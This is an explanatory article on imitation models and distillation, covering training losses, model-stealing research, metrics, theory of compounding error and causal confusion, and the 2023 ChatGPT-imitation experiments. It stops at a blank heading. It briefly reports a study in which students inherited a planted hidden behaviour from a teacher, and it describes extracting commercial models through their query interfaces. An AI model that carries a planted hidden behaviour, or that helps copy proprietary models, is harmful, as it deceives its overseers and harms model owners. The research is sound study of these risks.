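# Imitation models: why learning from a stronger model's outputs can fail outside the domain imitated

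## What an imitation model is and how its success is measured

An imitation model is a language model trained on text written by another, usually stronger, language model. Typically a developer sends many thousands of questions to a commercial model (the *teacher*) and trains a freely available model (the *student*) on the answers. The method costs little, and the student often performs almost as well as its teacher on the kinds of task that the collected answers cover (the *imitated domain*). On other tasks it may not improve, or may do worse than before. Researchers have argued since 2023 about when and why this happens.

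Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) distinguish local from broad imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Local imitation copies the teacher on one task, such as judging the sentiment of tweets. Broad imitation aims to copy everything the teacher does, which requires an extremely varied collection of answers and a student that generalises from them much as the teacher would.

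### Training on a teacher's text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. The *base model* is the student before the imitation began, whatever training it had already received.

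The usual way to imitate is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer takes a prompt and the teacher's answer to it, a series of tokens y₁ to yₙ, and adjusts the student to make that answer more probable. Training pushes down this quantity, the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

Here p(y₂), for example, is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's second token, given the prompt and the teacher's first token. The sum normally excludes the prompt's tokens.

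Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Tanzania and the teacher answers "It is Dodoma", taken as three tokens. The base model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.8 and "Dodoma" 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. If training raises the first two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.98 and leaves the third unchanged, the loss falls by more than a third, to 0.05 + 0.02 + 1.39 = 1.46. The student has learned how the teacher starts a sentence, but it has learned nothing about Tanzania. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the teacher's answer is true, so a wrong answer trains the student in the same way as a right one.

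Many recent collections of answers include *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before its final answer. SFT trains on the tokens in a trace in the same way as those in the answer.

### Text and probabilities

A teacher's text carries less information than the probabilities behind it. On the question above, the teacher might have assigned "Dodoma" a probability of 0.85, "Dar es Salaam" 0.12 and "Oslo" almost nothing, but the text shows only "Dodoma". A developer who has the probabilities can train the student to match all of them at every position, so the student also learns which wrong answers are close and which are absurd.

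Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named this kind of training distillation and showed how much a model can learn from the small probabilities. They trained a small network to match a large one's probabilities for images of handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the slight probability of "3" that the large network gave to some 2s and 8s, which labels alone could hardly have taught it.

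Research on copying commercial systems has measured how much an imitator loses when it can't see the original model's probabilities. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) could solve for the exact parameters of a simple classifier with d inputs from about d + 1 queries when the service returned its confidence along with each label. With labels alone, their attacks on some kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) copied a classifier with 256 categories and kept between 0.76 and 0.84 of the original accuracy using only the top label, compared with 0.96 using the five largest probabilities. For language models, the loss seems to vary a good deal. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), students that saw only text picked up 77% as much of a planted hidden behaviour as students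 that matched probabilities in one setting, and 49% as much in another.

Customers of a commercial model can send it any input but normally get only text back. Gudibande and colleagues note that the provider hides the next-token probabilities, the training data and the architecture. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, companies also typically obscure their models' full reasoning traces, because these are a prime target for copying. A model's developer, or anyone who has downloaded its weights, does not face these limits and can distil from the probabilities.

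The term distillation has broadened to cover any training of a student model on a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. An imitation model is therefore made by one kind of distillation, usually without access to the teacher's internals. The teacher and student may come from the same base model (*same-origin*) or from different ones (*cross-origin*). Copying a rival's commercial model is nearly always cross-origin.

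### Reinforcement learning

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers, which needs no teacher. The developer gives the model problems that a program can mark, such as a calculation with a known result or a piece of code that must pass certain tests. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, training makes the tokens of those two more probable and the tokens of the other six less probable. The model learns from its own writing, whereas under SFT it always continues someone else's. But the reward carries little information because it is one number for a whole attempt, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out, while a teacher can give feedback on each token. If all eight attempts fail, the model has no correct attempt to learn from. *On-policy distillation* combines the two methods by having the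 student write and the teacher score every token.

### A short history

Model copying began as two separate lines of work. Hinton and colleagues wanted to compress a large network, or an average of many, into one small enough to serve users. Tramèr and colleagues, who came from computer security, treated copying as theft and extracted models from the paid prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Orekondy and colleagues then copied a commercial face-analysis service for about $30 in queries. Wallace, Stern and Song extended this work to language in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), training what they called imitation models on the output of Google's, Bing's and Systran's translators. Their English-to-German copies scored within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

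All of these were local imitations. Broad imitation became popular in March 2023, shortly after Meta released LLaMA, a capable base model, to researchers. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The answers cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the student authors compared the two models' outputs blind and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They also published some of Alpaca's mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

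Two and a half weeks later, LMSYS released *Vicuna* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained for about $300 on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. LMSYS advertised it as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Within months, Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims and found that broad imitation had closed little of the gap in ability with ChatGPT.

The practice returned in a different form in 2025, when DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning to train smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning traces from its R1 model. Hugging Face reports that by mid-2026 most frontier laboratories were also distilling within their own model families, often from teachers that were no bigger than the student but had been specialized in a single field through reinforcement learning.

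### Inside and outside the imitated domain

A question is *in-distribution* for a student if it resembles the training data, and *out-of-distribution* otherwise. It can differ from the training data in subject, difficulty, format or the combination of skills it requires. Suppose a student has learned from a teacher's solutions to school algebra problems, each posed in a few English sentences and ending in a number. A question about contract law changes the subject, and an olympiad algebra problem changes the difficulty. Presenting the same school problem as a multiple-choice item, or in the middle of a long conversation, changes the format. Writing a program that does algebra requires a new combination of skills if the student has seen algebra and programming only in separate examples. Real tests often mix these changes, so a poor score on a multiple-choice olympiad paper could be due to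 the difficulty, the format or both.

Whether a task is outside the domain depends on the imitation data, not on all the data the student was ever trained on. The algebra student's base model was probably pretrained on a lot of legal text, so it has some ability in law that the imitation training could disturb, even though the imitation data contains no legal questions.

Older experiments show that a student model can still do well outside the domain it imitated. Wallace and colleagues trained their English-to-German copies on news sentences and tested them on transcripts of talks, where they scored within 0.9 BLEU of the commercial systems. Orekondy and colleagues copied a classifier of 200 bird species using a general collection of photographs that included almost none of those species, and the copy still reached 0.89 of the original's accuracy. Neither experiment is much like training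 a chatbot on algebra to improve its answers about law, though. In both, the subject changed but the task stayed the same. The translation students also had about 4.5 million sentences to learn from, and the bird student had the teacher's probabilities.

### Measuring what the student gained

One could score a student model on how often it agrees with its teacher or on how often it is right. The two scores differ where the teacher is wrong. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) defines one error against the teacher and another against the truth, and proves that when imitation is perfect, the gap between them equals the teacher's own error. For questions about ability, the score against correct answers matters more than agreement with the teacher.

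That score needs a starting point. The *share of the gap closed* supplies it:

share = (student score − base score) ÷ (teacher score − base score)

It is 0% if the student is no better than its base model, 100% if it has caught up with its teacher, and negative if it has got worse. A cruder figure, common in announcements, is the student's score divided by the teacher's. Here are both for the algebra student, with invented scores in per cent:

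| Test | Base | Student | Teacher | Share of the gap closed | Student ÷ teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School algebra | 40 | 72 | 80 | 80% | 90% |
| Chemistry | 60 | 60 | 75 | 0% | 80% |
| Contract law | 70 | 66 | 80 | −40% | 83% |

By the simple ratio, the student appears to do reasonably well in every domain, and better in law, where training harmed it, than in chemistry, where training had no effect. In those two rows, the ratio mostly reflects ability the base model already had.

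The ratio of the student's score to the teacher's is less misleading when the student starts near zero. Orekondy and colleagues reported all their results as ratios. On their 200-way bird classification, guessing scores 0.5%, so the ratio nearly equals the share of the gap between starting point and teacher that the student closed. On their five-way grading of eye disease, guessing already scores 20%, and a ratio of 0.82 becomes a share of about 73% when measured from guessing. Language models start much closer to the teacher. Vicuna's "90%" was also a ratio: GPT-4, as judge, gave its answers 638 points in total and ChatGPT's 693, which is 92%. In a separate pairing, GPT-4 gave LLaMA, Vicuna's base model, 513 points to Vicuna's 694, so LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's total before any imitation training. A proper share can't be calculated from these figures, because Vicuna's own total differed by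 56 points between the two pairings and LMSYS published no direct pairing of LLaMA with ChatGPT. LMSYS labelled the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

This share was in use before it was applied to chatbots. Hinton and colleagues reported that a distilled speech recogniser had kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging ten models. Burns and colleagues used the same share in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where a weak model teaches a strong one, and named it "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the starting point in that setting is the weak teacher's score and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers.

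This measure divides by the gap between the teacher's score and the base model's, so when the two are almost equal, a change of one point can swing the share widely. If the base model is already ahead, the sign flips and an improvement counts as a loss. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) declares the measure invalid in such cases, one of which had a starting score of 0.894 and a "ceiling" of 0.865. The sensible remedy is to report the raw score differences beside every share, as *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) does in its study of very small students that summarise and classify text. Its results also show that a single average is not enough, since the students closed 92% of the gap in summary length but 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source.

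A share near zero means the student failed to gain a skill, perhaps because the data never exercised it or because the base model was too weak to learn it. A share well below zero means the training damaged a skill the student already had. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart without the base model's score. Even with that score, a small negative share may not reflect a real loss of skill. A score near 70% on a test of 200 questions has a standard error of about three points, so the four-point fall in law above might be chance. A student that has learned to reply in friendly paragraphs may also lose marks, with its knowledge intact, on a test whose marking program expects one word.

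High scores can also mislead if test questions or close variants were in the training data. This problem is called *contamination*, and *decontamination* is the attempt to remove such material from the data. A *private benchmark*, whose questions are unpublished, lowers the risk.

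## Theory and small-scale experiments: why copying behaviour need not copy ability

Years before anyone trained a chatbot on ChatGPT's answers, researchers who taught machines to drive and play games from demonstrations noticed that a student could predict its teacher's next action almost perfectly and still perform badly. They proposed that a small error can take the student into situations its teacher never demonstrated, or that the student can copy the teacher's actions by relying on the wrong cues. Language model researchers later added a third explanation, that the teacher acts on knowledge the student doesn't have.

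In the older literature, the teacher is called an *expert* and can be a person or a program. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or *state*. *Behaviour cloning* means fitting a policy to the expert's recorded states and actions. SFT on a teacher's text is behaviour cloning in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token.

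### Errors that compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a student policy is cloned from an expert's demonstrations, the extra loss from its errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the expert with average probability ε on the states the expert visits. The chance that the student ever leaves the expert's path is then at most Tε. After leaving it, the student may reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives an expected extra loss of at most T²ε.

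Here is the effect for a student that errs once in 1,000 steps:

| Steps (T) | Extra cost if each error spoils one step | Extra cost if the student never recovers | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the cost for the student that never recovers. Its cost stays below the bound because the bound also covers the worst timing, in which all the errors fall on the first step.

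*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen showing that this growth can actually occur. The setup is close to that of a language model. During training, the student predicts each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it relies on its own previous prediction. With an error rate of 0.001 in training, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100, rather than the 0.1 one might expect.

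Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. First the expert performs the task and the student trains on the recording, as in ordinary cloning. Then the student performs the task, and the expert labels every state the student reached with the action the expert would have taken. The labelled states are added to the original data, the student retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the data includes the kinds of situations the student's mistakes lead to and how to recover from them.

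To see why this helps, suppose the student acts for the first few steps and the expert then takes over. Letting the student act for one more step does harm only if it errs there, and one error adds at most u to the total cost when the expert acts from then on. Extending the student's turn T times, until it does the whole task, therefore adds at most uTε, where ε is the student's error rate on the states it reaches itself. DAgger trains on those states and plain cloning does not. If the expert can always recover within about three steps, u is about 3, and the student in the table would add at most 0.3 to the total cost over 100 steps and 1.2 over 400. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

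Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller learned to steer from the screen image by copying a human player on a track that floats in space. When trained only on the human's laps, the controller kept falling off the track. Adding more of these laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and never showed the human recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

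In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its demonstrations never included getting past an obstacle the player was already touching, and the cloned player often got stuck against one. Its performance again stopped improving with more demonstrations. The player trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, in stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

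Their third experiment is closer to language, and the effect was much smaller. The task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. A model that ignored the previous letter identified 82% of letters. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that the model's output affects only a small part of its input here, since the image of the next letter is the same whatever the model predicted for the last one. The words also averaged only about eight letters. A language model writing a long answer is more exposed to its own errors, because everything after the prompt is its own text.

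#### A weaker dependence on length

Ross and Bagnell's result leaves open how small ε becomes with a given amount of data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reworked this part of the argument for the log loss, which SFT uses. This loss is summed over a whole demonstration, so minimising it brings the student's distribution over complete sequences close to the expert's. This let them bound the chance that the student departs from the expert anywhere in the task, without first bounding the error at each step and multiplying by T.

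For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, their guarantee is

expert's expected reward − student's expected reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) ÷ n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the student could end up with, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear. Suppose a task earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the student chooses among a million policies, and δ is 0.01. With 10,000 demonstrations, the student's success rate is then within about 1.5 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. If each step carries its own reward, R grows with T and so does the loss, but in proportion to T and not to its square.

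The two results are compatible because the T²ε bound holds for any given ε, while Foster and colleagues show that under their conditions the overall chance of a departure falls faster with data than the older analysis assumed. They also prove that, under the same conditions, no method that queries the expert can do better in every case.

Those conditions are hard for an imitation model to meet. The student must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly and must use the same parameters at every step. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, meets the second condition, but a 7-billion-parameter student probably fails the first if its teacher is far larger. Foster and colleagues show that the dependence on length can return when no available policy matches the expert, under some measures of the mismatch, and they leave a full treatment to later work. The guarantee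 is also weaker when the teacher samples its tokens at random. The error then shrinks with the square root of n, and tasks with a reward at every step again need a number of demonstrations that grows as T², with or without further access to the expert. For tasks with a single mark for success, the number needed still does not depend on length.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. Each student had the same network design as its expert, so the student could in principle match the expert. For a simulated walking figure, the gap between expert and student did not depend on length between 50 and 500 steps, and in an Atari shooting game it shrank slightly as episodes got longer. In a language task, small transformers learned to close a series of open brackets in the right order. But here, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the students did worse as the required length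 rose from 10 to 40. The researchers attribute this to longer series needing a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. Longer real questions are often harder too, so a student that fails on long problems may be failing because of their difficulty rather than their length.

Foster and colleagues also built a case where querying the expert helps for a reason unrelated to length. The expert's opening move follows a very complicated pattern, but any opening is easy to correct at the next step. A student trained by cloning needs a lot of data to learn the pattern, while one trained with DAgger can learn the correction instead.

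Even when the theory is reassuring, training loss may predict performance poorly. Block, Foster and colleagues found in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2024) that the noise in ordinary training updates barely changed a cloned policy's loss but made its reward on long tasks swing sharply from one update to the next.

If compounding error is important for language models, an imitation model should fall further behind its teacher as answers get longer, even on prompts from the imitated domain, and it should do especially badly after its own mistakes. It should also benefit from on-policy distillation, a method for language models that is related to DAgger. But compounding error cannot by itself explain failure outside the imitated domain. Both bounds assume that the student's test tasks come from the same source as the demonstrations, so they don't apply when a student trained on algebra is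 asked about contract law.

### Rules that fit the same demonstrations

A set of demonstrations is usually consistent with many rules, some of which work only in situations like those demonstrated. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first model's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second model's images are the same, but with the dashboard covered. In the recordings the light predicts braking very well, so the first model can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. The second model has to use another cue, such as a pedestrian ahead, and drives well.

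De Haan and colleagues tested versions of the brake-light thought experiment in a simple hill-climbing task, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In each, they added the expert's previous action to what the student saw. In the games it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action helps to predict the next. All the students had almost no error on demonstrations held out from training, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never earned it. In Pong, the student that saw the number played worse than the student without it, even though it predicted the held-out demonstrations better.

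They found the same pattern in driving results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in a realistic video game. A student that saw the car's recent positions had a lower score on a measure of prediction error than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989). But when it drove, it covered less distance (145 units against 269). It also needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the reported spreads for these two measures overlap.

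More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve the problem, because the misleading cue is present in all of them. Statistical tests on the recordings couldn't pick out the real causes either. In the hill-climbing task, once de Haan and colleagues accounted for the previous state and action, the real causes and the misleading cue all looked nearly irrelevant to the expert's action.

The paper's solution was to train one network that could work from any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the task and keep the one that earned the most reward. For the hill-climbing task and the hopping robot, this identified the correct inputs within tens of attempts. Asking the expert about selected states also helped on these two tasks, though not on the Atari games. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels for hill climbing and tens of thousands for the hopping robot.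 All of these methods use information that the demonstrations lack, either a reward or the expert's reaction to an unusual state.

The problem persists in current robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists cases from earlier work, including driving policies that learn a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each case has so far needed its own fix. At least one group diagnoses such failures differently, attributing them to feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs, which would make them a form of compounding error.

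Unlike the compounding-error bounds, this argument applies to new kinds of question. Suppose every problem in the algebra student's data that contains the word "altogether" calls for addition. A student that adds whenever it sees the word will reproduce all of those answers and pass a test on held-out problems from the same collection. It will fail when a problem uses the word differently or calls for addition without it. An imitation model's low loss and high score inside the imitated domain could therefore be poor evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

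We can't predict from this argument which rule a particular student will learn. The robots and game players mostly started from random parameters, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text and may have learned a sound rule for addition before it sees the teacher's outputs. Reasoning traces also narrow the choice of rules, since the student has to reproduce the steps as well as the answer, but only for the solution methods the traces cover. Small control tasks can't show how often language models learn such shortcuts from a teacher, so that has to be measured in language models themselves.

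### Answers that the student does not know

Leo Gao described a further problem in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Imagine a teacher that knows where a certain small river rises, and a student that doesn't. The student might give one region a probability of 40%, a second 35% and a third 25%. Since the teacher always names a region outright, the student minimises its loss over many such questions by naming regions outright too, in those proportions. In symbols, if h stands for the fact that the student is missing, the best imitation is

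P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, h) × P(h)

with the sum running over everything h might be. Writing an answer with these probabilities is equivalent to guessing h and then replying as if the guess were something the student had looked up. If its probabilities are sensible, the student in this example will be right about 35% of the time, but it will sound as certain as its teacher every time.

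The same reasoning applies to asking for help. If a teacher asks a clarifying question in 5% of conversations because it lacks information in 5% of them, a perfect imitator will also ask in 5%, even if it lacks information in 40%. Gao extends the point to skills. A student that is worse than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely, and one that is better will use it more than it needs to. Gao considers the worst feature of this failure to be that nothing in the output marks which statements were guesses. RL should push a model towards the right level of confidence, since misplaced confidence loses reward, but the developer then needs a reward that can't easily be gamed.

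John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to imitation models in an April 2023 talk, which The Decoder reported. He compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts and described fine-tuning as teaching the model to turn that graph into answers. If the model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, training it on that answer teaches it to state what it knows. But if it has never come across the film about Han Solo, training it to answer a question about the title with the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to produce a title without knowing one. Training it to give wrong answers to questions it could answer teaches it to withhold what it knows.

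But whoever writes the data rarely knows what is in the model's graph. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, as in Alpaca, would learn to follow instructions and also to make things up more often. He suggested including examples of admitting uncertainty, then using RL to teach the model when to do so. Goldberg, in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), and Gudibande and colleagues raised the same conjecture that spring, according to Gekhman and colleagues, whose experiment is described below.

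#### A direct test

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and first worked out which answers the base model knew. They wrote ten prompts for each question, each with different worked examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on questions not in the training data.

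The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its score on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training data barely changed the score at that stage, but they lowered accuracy when training continued for 50 passes and the model learned them all. The table shows accuracy in per cent at both stages for training sets containing only one kind of fact.

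| How the base model did on the training facts | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Test questions it reliably knew, early stop | Test questions it reliably knew, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Only a sampled answer ever right | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
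| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the questions wrong that it had reliably answered before. Such damage would make the share of the gap closed negative. The best training facts were those that the base model knew unreliably. After fine-tuning on these, the model answered 70% of similar questions correctly, compared with 60% after fine-tuning on facts it knew well. Fine-tuning can therefore make existing knowledge easier to use, as well as change a model's style.

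Across all the training sets, a simple linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

By this formula, learning the unknown half of a mixed training set lowers the model's score by about four points. The effect also spread to seven types of question that the training data left out, though the penalty there was 3.0, compared with 8.3 for the types it included. Learning unfamiliar answers about where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company, as one would expect if it were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge.

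Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right at its peak, falling to 38.8% after long training. The model trained on the relabelled answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy did not fall with longer training. Across all questions, relabelling reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. The model trained on relabelled answers would therefore score lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

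This is good evidence for the mechanism but not quite a test of imitation, because the training answers came from a database of facts and not from a stronger model. The experiments also covered only one model and very short answers. Lin and colleagues, whom Gekhman and colleagues cite, came a little closer. They trained a model on text that a pretrained model had written with and without retrieved documents, and the text written with documents made the trained model less factual. The amount of training also matters a lot. A developer who makes only a few passes through a teacher's answers may stop before the student has learned many of the facts it didn't know, which would avoid most of the harm but also leave the student without that knowledge.

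Later work has raised doubts about whether a habit of guessing is the whole explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two earlier findings that suggest different mechanisms. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its reply resembles the replies to unfamiliar questions in its training data, as Gao and Schulman would expect. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of that answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model could therefore be wrong because it has learned to guess or because a newly learned name has become too probable in unrelated contexts. Guessing seems to explain more easily the damage to unrelated types of question in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, since a place name would be an odd answer to a question about a founder, but both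 could be happening.

If the missing-knowledge argument is right, an imitation model's answers will become more fluent and assured while their factual accuracy stays flat or falls. The harm will depend on how much of the teacher's text goes beyond what the student has already learned, so the same answers could help a large base model but mislead a small one. The argument applies less clearly to reasoning. A student given only the result of a long calculation has to guess, as it does with an unfamiliar fact, but a teacher that writes out the working may break the problem into steps the student can already do.

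## Experiments on imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The developers of the first broad imitation models thought, based on judges' comparisons of pairs of answers, that their models nearly matched the ones they imitated. Taori and colleagues were surprised that Alpaca nearly tied with text-davinci-003, and acknowledged that their comparison was limited in scale and variety. LMSYS tested Vicuna on 80 questions that GPT-4 helped write, ten in each of eight categories such as role play, estimation and coding. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of them. LMSYS noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning.

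In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues posted results from checking such claims with tests that have right answers. Several of them had just built their own imitation model, Koala. The published version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), adds two benchmarks and softens the conclusion.

### The design

The teacher was ChatGPT. The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. Each student was trained with ordinary SFT for one pass through its imitation data, which ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

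To imitate ChatGPT broadly, the researchers gathered text that its users had already made public. Their collection, ShareGPT-Mix, held about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord channels. Its requests were more varied than those in a well-known academic set of instructions. A typical request scored 8% on BLEU, the measure of word overlap, against its closest match in the collection, compared with 61% in the academic set. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests, 31% asked for a piece of writing, 16% asked a general question and 16% concerned code.

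To test local imitation, which means imitating ChatGPT on a single task, "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions about things that have Wikipedia pages. The researchers took ten questions and their answers from the benchmark, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked it to write more like them. This produced 6,000 questions with answers a few words long.

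They then tested the students in two ways. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers saw a student's answer beside ChatGPT's and chose the better one or called it a tie. Three of the 71 workers voted on each pair, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The other tests were benchmarks: Natural Questions, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and short programming problems (HumanEval). The 2024 version added school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and news articles to summarise.

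### High ratings and flat scores

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure includes ties, so a perfect copy of ChatGPT would also score 70% if workers called 40% of the pairs ties. The result suggests near parity, as Taori and colleagues and LMSYS had reported. More imitation data hardly raised the ratings, while a larger base model did. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern, though they favoured ChatGPT slightly more often than the workers' ratings did.

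The benchmarks gave a different picture. On MMLU, HumanEval, Natural Questions and GSM8K, students trained on ShareGPT-Mix scored no better than their base models or somewhat worse, however much of it they saw. On Natural Questions, Gudibande and colleagues reported exact scores, from which one can calculate the share of the gap closed:

| Student | Imitation data | Score (%) | Change from base | Share of the gap closed |
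|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | – | – |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | −7 | −50% |
| LLaMA 7B | Local | 22 | +5 | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | – | – |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | −5 | −45% |
| LLaMA 13B | Local | 27 | +7 | 64% |
| ChatGPT (teacher) | – | 31 | – | – |

The small local set of 6,000 short questions closed between a third and two thirds of the gap. The broad collection had many times more text but made the students worse at this task.

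Summarising was an exception to the pattern. Broad imitation raised the 7B student's ROUGE-1 score, which measures the overlap in single words with a reference summary, from 22.2 to 28.7, and the 13B student's from 27.3 to 30.7. ChatGPT scored 39.9, so the students closed 37% and 27% of the gap. Students trained only on ChatGPT's summaries closed 40% and 51%. What these students learned carried over to news articles, although the summaries they trained on were of Reddit posts. A summary needs few facts that aren't in the article, which may be why broad imitation helped here and not on Natural Questions. The gain could also be fairly shallow, since broad imitation raised the 13B student's overlap in pairs of words only from 11.6 to 11.9, compared with 17.0 for ChatGPT.

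#### The base model

Scores on every benchmark rose with the size of the base model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should improve the base model instead of collecting imitation data. Their results support this advice only for broad imitation. On Natural Questions, training on 6,000 targeted examples helped more than nearly doubling the model's size. The 7B model with this training scored 22, and the 13B model without imitation training scored 20.

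GPT-2 and LLaMA, the base models in the Berkeley experiment, differ in pretraining as well as size. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) kept size roughly constant by training four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of human-written and machine-written answers. Average scores across six tests were 22.2 for OPT, 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for LLaMA-2. The scores rose with the amount of pretraining text, which ranged from 180 billion tokens to 2 trillion. This supports the claim about base models better than the Berkeley experiment did.

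### What the students copied

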